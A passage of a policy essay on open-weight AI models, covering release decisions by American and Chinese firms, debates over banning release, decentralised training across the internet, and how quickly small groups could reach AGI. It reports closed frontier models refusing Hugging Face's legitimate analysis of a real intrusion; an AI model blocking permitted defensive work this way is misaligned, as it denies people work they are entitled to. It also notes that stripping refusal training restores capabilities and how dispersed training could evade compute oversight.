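A small number of companies release the open-weight models near the frontier. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the key releases since 2023. Every entry from 2024 onwards comes from an American or a Chinese company, and the four for 2026 come from two companies, Z.ai and Moonshot.

Companies that release model weights can stop at any time. Meta's Llama models account for four of the first seven entries on Lambert's timeline, but Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max. The old Llama files are still in circulation, but by 2026 the important open models came from new training runs at other companies.

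Chinese companies currently have good reasons to release their models' weights. According to Webster, open models bring them attention, which helps them attract investment and staff. The companies also have too few chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next models, and anyone who downloads a model runs it on their own chips. Uren reports that a product director at Z.ai said the company had to be open "right now for people to use our models". A government order to stop would override these reasons. Webster is certain that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

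Beijing may yet restrict open-weight models. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for making AI secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because anyone using a model to reach many Chinese people would have to do it on platforms the state watches closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely trigger. A joint American and British assessment found the top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking, which may be why this hasn't happened yet. Uren cites reports that Beijing was already considering restricting exports of open-weight models.

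Premise 1 treats the survival of old models and the arrival of new ones as the same thing. If every company stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the existing models would remain available for good, but the lag would grow by about a month every month, less whatever other groups could gain by post-training the old models. The lags of 2026 are therefore short partly because of what companies and governments have chosen to allow. A halt to releases would hold only if closed developers kept their weights secure, since stolen weights spread just as well as published ones.

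### The debate over restricting release

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, including sanctions and a ban on their use by American companies. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions. The signatories argue that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, rather than on a single frontier model (Microsoft, 2026). *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic did not sign. Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

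A ban on using Chinese models would have done little to contain them, because the files would have remained available everywhere else. The Atlantic Council asks how the law would treat an American company that runs a copy on its own servers, or a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, also rejects a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, whether or not it publishes them. He calls open-weight models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. Masnick replies that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good.

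Restrictions could do much more before release than after it. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their country of origin. According to a Tech Policy Press article, the industry is right that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but there is no reason to exempt them from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, similarly object to treating fully open and fully closed as the only choices.

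In the United States, such rules would face the same free-speech problem that encryption controls did in the 1990s. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Outside the United States, much of the argument is about sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign companies. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, raise both sovereignty and the question of whether anyone could implement a ban. The think tank CNAS also took up sovereignty in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*.

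There is a strong case for openness. AISI warns about open models, but it also points out that people can run them without sending their data to anyone, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. After the attack in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A rule that held back only models with dangerous abilities would preserve many of these benefits, but it might have prevented Hugging Face's analysis, since a model that can reconstruct an attack can probably help to carry one out.

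One country restricting release on its own would also achieve little. Just Security argues that closing American open models would not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese ones. If China alone restricted release, American companies could fill part of the gap, as Amazon's Ergo shows. But nearly all the leading open models come from these two countries, so if both restricted release, the public would get few new open models near the frontier. The two governments would have to agree, which is difficult but far easier than tracking down every copy of a released model's weights.

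### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the model's weights, a less drastic step than keeping them private. Maier found the company's announcement unusually frank about how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Refusal training teaches a model to decline tasks it can still do, so removing the refusals restores the ability. Removing them restores less if the model never learned the skill properly.

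However, the protection is partial at best. Many hacking skills are probably ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot did not want to remove because it advertises the model as a rival to the top American ones at coding. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable data and enough chips can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

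## Training one model across the internet

If the American and Chinese governments stopped their companies from releasing weights, anyone who wanted a new open model near the frontier would have to train one. Premise 2 is that costs will fall until a small group can afford this. The strongest technical version of the premise hardly depends on falling costs, because thousands of people who each own a few chips could pool them over the internet without anyone buying a data centre. Researchers have made this far more practical since 2023, but the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier model.

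### Why training normally needs chips close together

Training adjusts a model's weights many thousands of times. For each adjustment, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the direction to change each weight. The simplest way to divide the work is *data parallelism*, in which each machine has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. Before starting the next batch, the machines average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way.

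A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so averaging gradients means moving a lot of data. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so at 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving the average would take about eight days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

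Data centres avoid this problem with special cabling that carries hundreds of gigabits a second, about a thousand times what machines on the internet typically get (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Ordinary training software also needs every machine to stay connected. If one drops out while they are exchanging data, the job stops and restarts from the last saved copy. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. A volunteer network can lose a machine every few minutes.

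Volunteers have to use the connections they already have, but a rich company can solve the problem by laying its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across 23 American sites connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each link would carry a hundred million times as much data as a home connection, yet the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The training would be distributed, but it would have a single owner, whom a government could find.

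### How low-communication training works

One solution is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine makes many adjustments to its own copy of the model, called local steps, before the machines average their changes. DiLoCo could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to train an equally good model. Epoch AI presents this as a naive extrapolation, and no published run of this kind comes near that size.

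The machines can also make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers they send, or by sending only the largest changes. The company Covenant AI did both when it trained Covenant-72B, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B*. Their method divides most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machines also took 30 local steps between exchanges, so total traffic fell more than 4,000-fold. To limit the loss of accuracy from rounding and omission, each machine records what it left out and adds it to later updates.

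With data parallelism, every participant still needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out home computers for all but small models. The start-up Pluralis instead gives each machine only a few of the model's layers, and the machines pass intermediate results along the chain. For its model Pluralis-8B, each machine would have had to send the next one 671 megabits for every passage of 4,096 *tokens* (short pieces of text), which takes several seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Avraham and colleagues restricted the form of the model's weights so that the machines could send about a hundredth as much data, and they found no harm to training in smaller experiments. Splitting a model by layers also suits large models, because as a model gets wider, the computation grows faster than the data passed between machines.

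*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) tests a more radical method, in which each machine trains its own block of the model without waiting for signals from the others. On a small text dataset, the assembled model predicted text almost as well as one trained normally. A version run over the public internet did noticeably worse.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training because much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which a machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to post-train INTELLECT-2, starting from an open model with 32 billion weights. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though decentralisation may not have been the reason. Prime Intellect then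 trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

Fine-tuning over the internet is improving too. The method in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) adapts open-weight models over slow connections more than 40 times as fast as uncompressed training, without losing quality. A network could use methods like this to improve a released model such as Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 is so large that volunteers would have to split each copy between them.

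### What people have trained so far

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, Lidin and colleagues, Avraham and colleagues, and the model card for Teutonic-I. The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the standard estimate that training takes about six operations per weight per token. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Model | Year | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
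|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Protocol Model 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | not given | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| Teutonic-I | 2026 | 8.6 billion | not given | not given |
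| Grok 4 (frontier, for comparison) | 2025 | not given | not given | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The early models were poor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Consilience scored 24%. Nous Research, which developed Consilience, had mainly wanted to prove that such a run was possible. It says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it is now "moving from provability to performance".

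Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B's machines worked for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates. INTELLECT-1's machines took more than eight minutes to do so for a model a seventh of the size. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026) estimates in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million and hoped to match OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by the end of that year.

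Covenant-72B also required more than home computers, since each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained in May and June 2026, is better evidence of what ordinary computer owners can do. Most of the 330 contributing machines used consumer graphics cards, and they joined and left throughout the 40 days. Together, the machines did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have. Using such hardware meant training on a smaller scale, and Pluralis-8B took only about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's computation.

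Contestants built Teutonic-I by taking turns at improving the best model so far, rather than by training jointly. They did this between June and August 2026, and the organisers adopted a new version only if it predicted text measurably better, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The model scored 75% on MMLU with about an eighth as many weights as Covenant-72B. Contestants could use any data and hardware, including a data centre, so this result is weak evidence about training over slow connections. The project's creator had promised a model with a trillion weights, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*.

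All these projects also had organisers. In Pluralis-8B, a single server decided which machines could join and issued credentials that expired unless the server renewed them. Pluralis' own machines handled the first and last parts of the model, so the company could have ended the run at any time. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware, but its participants exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it. Covenant AI said he had suspended payments to its project, which Steeves denied having the power to do, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after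 Covenant AI exit*. Even if Steeves is right, a government that wanted to stop the run could have approached at least two companies, Covenant AI and Cloudflare.

### Whether such a network could reach the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs was growing about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

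Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will prevent frontier training across the internet. INTELLECT-1 used only local steps and moderate rounding. Epoch AI estimates that with stronger compression and better scheduling, a similar network could train with about 250 times as much compute, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is still a thirtieth of Grok 4's total, so a frontier run would depend on combining further techniques that nobody has tested together at scale. Covenant-72B already used stronger compression than this estimate assumed, which supports Epoch AI's optimism. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, was more sceptical when he worked at Epoch AI. He told Transformer, for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that the internet was too slow and unreliable to train a frontier model on ordinary computers.

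The harder problem is getting enough chips. In late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and each of the largest data centres held less than 2% of them. Many of the rest may sit idle for long periods, but their owners would have to agree to contribute them. To estimate how many owners might, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak in 2020, more than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but far short of the frontier in 2025. This may be an overestimate, because Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's work was very different from AI training and that its raw speed does not carry over directly. Training AI across the internet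 has also attracted much less interest so far. Pluralis received more than three million requests to join its 2026 run, but from only 612 internet addresses.

Bitcoin sets a much higher ceiling because it pays its miners. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion. Mining machines cannot train AI, but the same money would buy a data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Pluralis compares power use instead, noting that Bitcoin used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, around a hundred times as much as the largest centrally owned pools of computing. But an AI chip costs far more than a mining machine that uses the same power, so the dollar comparison is a better guide to what an AI network could afford.

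From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current pace of growth could last for three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years. By then, frontier runs growing 5-fold a year would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than ten times what the Bitcoin-sized network could support. Epoch AI's main forecast, that decentralised training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, therefore looks stronger than its own trend lines suggest.

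Growth also seems to have slowed in 2026. If the trend had continued from the largest run in Epoch AI's survey, someone would have trained a model with about 10²⁵ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that, and Pluralis-8B used even less.

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that the biggest companies will keep their chips out of such networks, since their own data centres are more efficient. It also assumes that a training network will not attract far more hardware than Bitcoin did, and that frontier companies will keep spending more.

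A global regime would deliberately change the last of these. Suppose governments froze the frontier at Grok 4's level. A network that was 1,000 times behind and growing 20-fold a year would catch up in a little over two years, if it could find the chips. It would have to be larger than Folding@home, but the size of Bitcoin would be enough. A regime that capped large data centres and ignored everything else might therefore last only a few years. However, Epoch AI's figures describe networks that nobody is trying to stop, and governments strict enough to freeze the frontier could also act against organisers, payments and chip sales. Better training methods would reduce the compute the networks need, and the speed of that improvement matters as much as the number of chips.

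### What changes for governments

Besides making AI development harder to detect and shut down, decentralised training could spread capabilities to more people. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the usual suppliers of open-weight models stopped releasing them, because a network could then become an alternative source. They also suggest that if thousands of independent machines could run a large model together once trained, data centres would no longer be an obvious place for governments to intervene. The organisers of the 2026 runs kept important powers, but full decentralisation is a stated goal in the field.

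For now, frontier developers remain easy to find. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Each site would be too large to keep secret, and the fibre between them would require conspicuous construction. This would make distributed training by large owners hard to hide, but reinforcement learning needs less communication and so could make both the large sites and the fibre unnecessary.

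The longer-term outlook is worse for rules that depend on detecting large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become physically hard to detect within a decade if dispersed methods keep improving, and questions the value of restricting fast networking equipment. But these methods reduce traffic between groups of chips more than within them. Each participant in Covenant-72B still needed eight closely connected chips, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the connections inside such machines and on their memory speed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that limits on cluster size would not be enough alone, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections would restore much of governments' ability to monitor training.

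Epoch AI draws the narrower lesson that decentralised projects set a minimum size for the models that rules about large data centres can control. On the evidence of 2026, that minimum is around the level of Covenant-72B. A volunteer effort as large as Folding@home would raise it to roughly the level of GPT-4. Whether this defeats the purpose of a regime depends on how dangerous a model of that size could become.

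### The case for decentralised training

The people building these networks see the lack of central control as the main benefit. Pluralis wants to challenge what it calls the "emerging oligopoly" of AI developers and guarantee everyone access to good models. Toth and Oprisa argue that whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier, so independent researchers depend on scarce capital and other people's data centres. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that decentralised training could move power from a few companies to a "larger federated collective", but only if it catches up with the frontier. He can imagine many models trained this way running on phones and laptops while companies keep the strongest models in the cloud.

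Kryś and colleagues see another advantage in leaving data where it is held. Hospitals or carmakers, for example, might let a model learn from their records if the records never left their own machines. Countries could also train a model together without sending data across borders. A network could offer these benefits even if its models were behind the frontier and it could be shut down.

Pluralis also wants contributors to be able to earn money from the models they help train. In its design, each participant holds only part of the model, and the company is working on ways to stop anyone from extracting the rest. If that worked, people could use the finished model only through the network, and it would not circulate as a file as Kimi K3 does. Pluralis-8B did not have this protection. Pluralis had machines working on every part of the model and saved copies during training, so it could have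 assembled the whole model itself.

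## When AGI would come within reach of a small group

Better training methods reduce the compute that a given level of capability requires. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, and it is the best reason to expect Premise 2 to come true. A group with a thousandth of the frontier's compute may be able to wait until it needs fewer chips, rather than find a thousand times as many. The wait depends mostly on how fast methods improve, and estimates range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

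### The catch-up formula

Suppose that training a model with some fixed level of capability takes N operations with today's methods, and that a group can afford only H. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is N/gᵗ. The group can train the model once this has fallen to H, so

t = ln(N / H) / ln(g)

This is the group's *catch-up time*. The yearly gain, g, is algorithmic progress multiplied by the yearly improvement in how much computation a dollar buys. A group that spends the same sum on new chips every year benefits from both, while one that has to keep using its old chips, perhaps because governments have stopped sales, benefits only from algorithmic progress.

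The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, applied this rate to a scenario in which the leading developers pause and a rogue actor does not. A rogue actor with a tenth of the leaders' compute would catch up in a little over two years.

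The table gives the catch-up time at this rate and at two others, chosen for illustration, with hardware held fixed.

| Yearly gain | Group with 10% of the compute needed | Group with 1% | Group with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (the need halves every 8 months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 (a regime slows research) | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17 years |
| 10 (AI speeds research up) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

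The last column roughly matches the position of Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet, relative to Grok 4. A group that can also buy better chips waits less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. That raises the yearly gain from 2.8 times to 3.9 times and cuts the waits for the first two groups to 1.7 and 3.4 years.

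Because the formula uses logarithms, the rate of progress matters more than the number of chips. At the historical rate of 2.8-fold a year, a group that gets ten times as much compute shortens its wait by 2.2 years. If the rate rises to tenfold a year, every group's wait falls by more than half.

### What else a small group would need

Nobody knows N for AGI. If Goertzel is right that AGI will run on ordinary machines, small groups already have enough compute and lack only the method. If AGI would take a hundred times as much compute as the largest training run so far, everyone would have to wait 4.4 years longer, at the historical rate, than if it took only as much as that run. Today's methods may also be unable to produce AGI with any amount of compute, in which case the formula does not apply until someone finds better methods.

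A small group could reach AGI even while falling further behind the leading companies every year, because AGI, as defined here, is a fixed level of capability. Frontier training compute is still growing 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), and the leading companies benefit from better methods too. If better methods give a 2.8-fold gain each year, a group whose compute never grows would need a year to make the progress that the frontier makes in about five months. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, up from 6 points a year before then.

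The final training run also uses only a small part of the compute needed to develop a new model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute on final runs in 2024 and about 90% on experiments. Chinese companies seem to have similar ratios. A group that had to do its own experiments on this scale would need ten times the compute of the final run, which adds another 2.2 years at the historical rate. A group that copies a published recipe can skip most of the experiments.

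A small group can't match what frontier developers spend on staff, data or compute, so it depends on what others publish, leak or sell. Salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing some earlier frontier models. Besides using public text, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

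### How fast methods are improving

The eight-month figure covers only pre-training in models up to 2023. By February 2026, when Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote the Epoch AI essay, his best guess had risen to 10-fold a year with post-training included, and he gave 80% odds that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. For a group with 1% of the compute it needs, that range means a wait of between 14 months and almost seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Amodei that is closer to the old figure, at about 4-fold a year. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found gains of roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold on tests of knowledge but more than 10-fold in mathematics and coding.

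*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark, Scher measured how fast the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards scores with better data was 57-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests, and took about a tenth of the compute to train.

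The method is fragile, since results for single scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. One commenter objected that the estimate depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. But newer models may score well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. Scher guessed 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold, and the commenter agreed that 3-fold was too low.

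These high figures describe how quickly others can repeat what someone has already done, which Scher distinguishes from progress at the frontier. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they can distil a stronger model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the abilities of an older model, BERT, for 3% of the compute. But he notes that distillation does not produce capabilities beyond those of the best existing model.

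That limits how far the 16-fold and 60-fold figures apply to a global regime. If the regime has kept the leading companies from building AGI, a small group has no AGI to distil and must build the first one itself, so the slower frontier rate applies. If somebody has already built AGI, and others can question it freely or download it, the faster rate applies and a small group might follow within a couple of years.

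### Why cheaper use does not mean cheaper training

The price of using AI has fallen faster than older estimates of algorithmic progress would suggest. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Some of that fall came from better hardware and competition between sellers. After allowing for both, the study attributes only about 3-fold a year to better methods.

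Developers can even lower the price of running models by spending more on training. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train a large model first and then distil it into a small one. Both methods give users the same quality from a cheaper model but raise the developer's bill. While the price of running models fell, the cost of training a frontier model rose 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

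Lower running costs mostly help people who already have a model. When developers enlarge a model, they usually increase its training data in proportion, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson point out that a user whose running costs fall tenfold can therefore afford to run a model that took a hundred times as much compute to train. But someone else must first train that model and make it available. A group that must train its own model saves less, though it still saves something because reinforcement learning also involves running the model.

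### Whether small groups gain as much as large ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that if a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute, as the formula assumes, models trained on small budgets will eventually be nearly as good as the best. They use a standard scaling law, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is training compute and L measures how badly the model predicts text. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor of 1.7, so the improvements keep getting smaller. They compare a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 to one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. The gap between the two developers' models widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

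Two models that differ only slightly in how well they predict text may still differ greatly in what they can do. A year later, three members of the same research group addressed this problem with others in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without one, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log log C. In chess, the best engines keep improving, but a cheap phone has long been able to beat the world champion.

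Building AGI means passing a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues say the same of dangerous capabilities that do most of their harm once a model has them at all, and say that controls on compute would then only delay access to them. Whether a small group's AGI could do much against the better systems of larger developers depends more on how the systems compare, and the better-equipped side might keep its lead.

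A second paper from the group undermines the assumption that everyone gains equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and Besiroglu's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern model, removed improvements from it one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for the improvements they could not test still left the total under 100-fold.

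They then trained models of different sizes with two designs, the LSTM and its replacement, the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extended to the training runs of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold total gain. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which help large runs more. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold over the whole period.

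Cunningham and colleagues summarise these findings as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the lower rate applied to small groups, a group with 1% of the compute it needs would wait 11 years even if no regime slowed research.

But the paper's "small" runs are much smaller than those of the groups in Premise 2. An H100 could complete a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds. The paper counts 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as a large run in 2023, and Covenant-72B used almost forty times that. Groups that can train at that scale already get the full benefit of the Transformer. It is still unknown whether later methods help only in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and experiments with tiny models can't settle this. Ho objects that the paper extrapolates its results across five orders of magnitude, although he finds the basic idea plausible.

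In an earlier study, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for efficiency gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. A statistical model in which all progress took this form did about as well as one with no progress at all. However, their data came from published models, and developers were using more compute every year, so it is hard to tell whether efficiency rose because time had passed or because the models were bigger. The controlled experiments are small, but they are better suited to that question.

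### Whether progress would continue without large experiments

A regime that capped training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Developers often find that ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues add that ideas that fail in a small model can work in a large one, so researchers without large computers may overlook the methods that matter most. They think limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow progress. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow if a pause reduces both the number of people working on capabilities and their compute.

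Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Better methods then raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until training compute increases. If AI development is at all like this, a cap on compute would also cap most of what better methods could achieve.

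They also offer a reason to doubt it. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs and had little reason to look for others. Under a cap, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs, but nobody knows how many exist. Better data might also keep producing gains. Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, though the companies responsible were still free to run large experiments.

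It is also unclear whether extra researchers could make up for missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but it was inconclusive. A slowdown seems much more likely than a complete stop, since universities and small companies would continue to publish and small experiments would be hard to ban. The 1.5-fold row in the table is a reasonable guess for a slowdown, but it is not based on measurement.

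### AI as a researcher

AI could push the rate the other way by doing the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would become self-sustaining, so that it kept accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips. They estimate that an efficiency gain of about 15% raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by one point, and that efficiency has risen in proportion to research effort. Progress would therefore become self-sustaining if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive.

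In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, and even a fourfold gain would amount to only 9% per point since early 2025. So AI was probably not yet accelerating its own development in this strong sense. But the figure is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Research can also speed up a good deal without becoming self-sustaining.

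Forecasts differ widely. In 2025, a panel of experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and methods, would triple by 2029, while a panel of experienced forecasters gave 8%. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Ho leans against an explosion of progress because he expects a shortage of compute to limit it, but he still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year.

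The largest developers would benefit from this before small groups, because automated AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Fogelson and colleagues note that companies may keep their methods secret, which would slow everyone else's progress, though a small group would still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared. A regime that stopped frontier development would also stop the largest automated research projects, unless it exempted them for the sake of safety. Carlsmith wants such an exemption but worries that the projects' discoveries would leak to illicit ones.

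However, no regime could return to the conditions of 2023, because capable open-weight models are already circulating and can do some of this research. Suppose a regime holds the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5 for five years, and then automated research somewhere raises it to 10. A group that started with 1% of the compute it needed would have enough after about six years instead of eleven.

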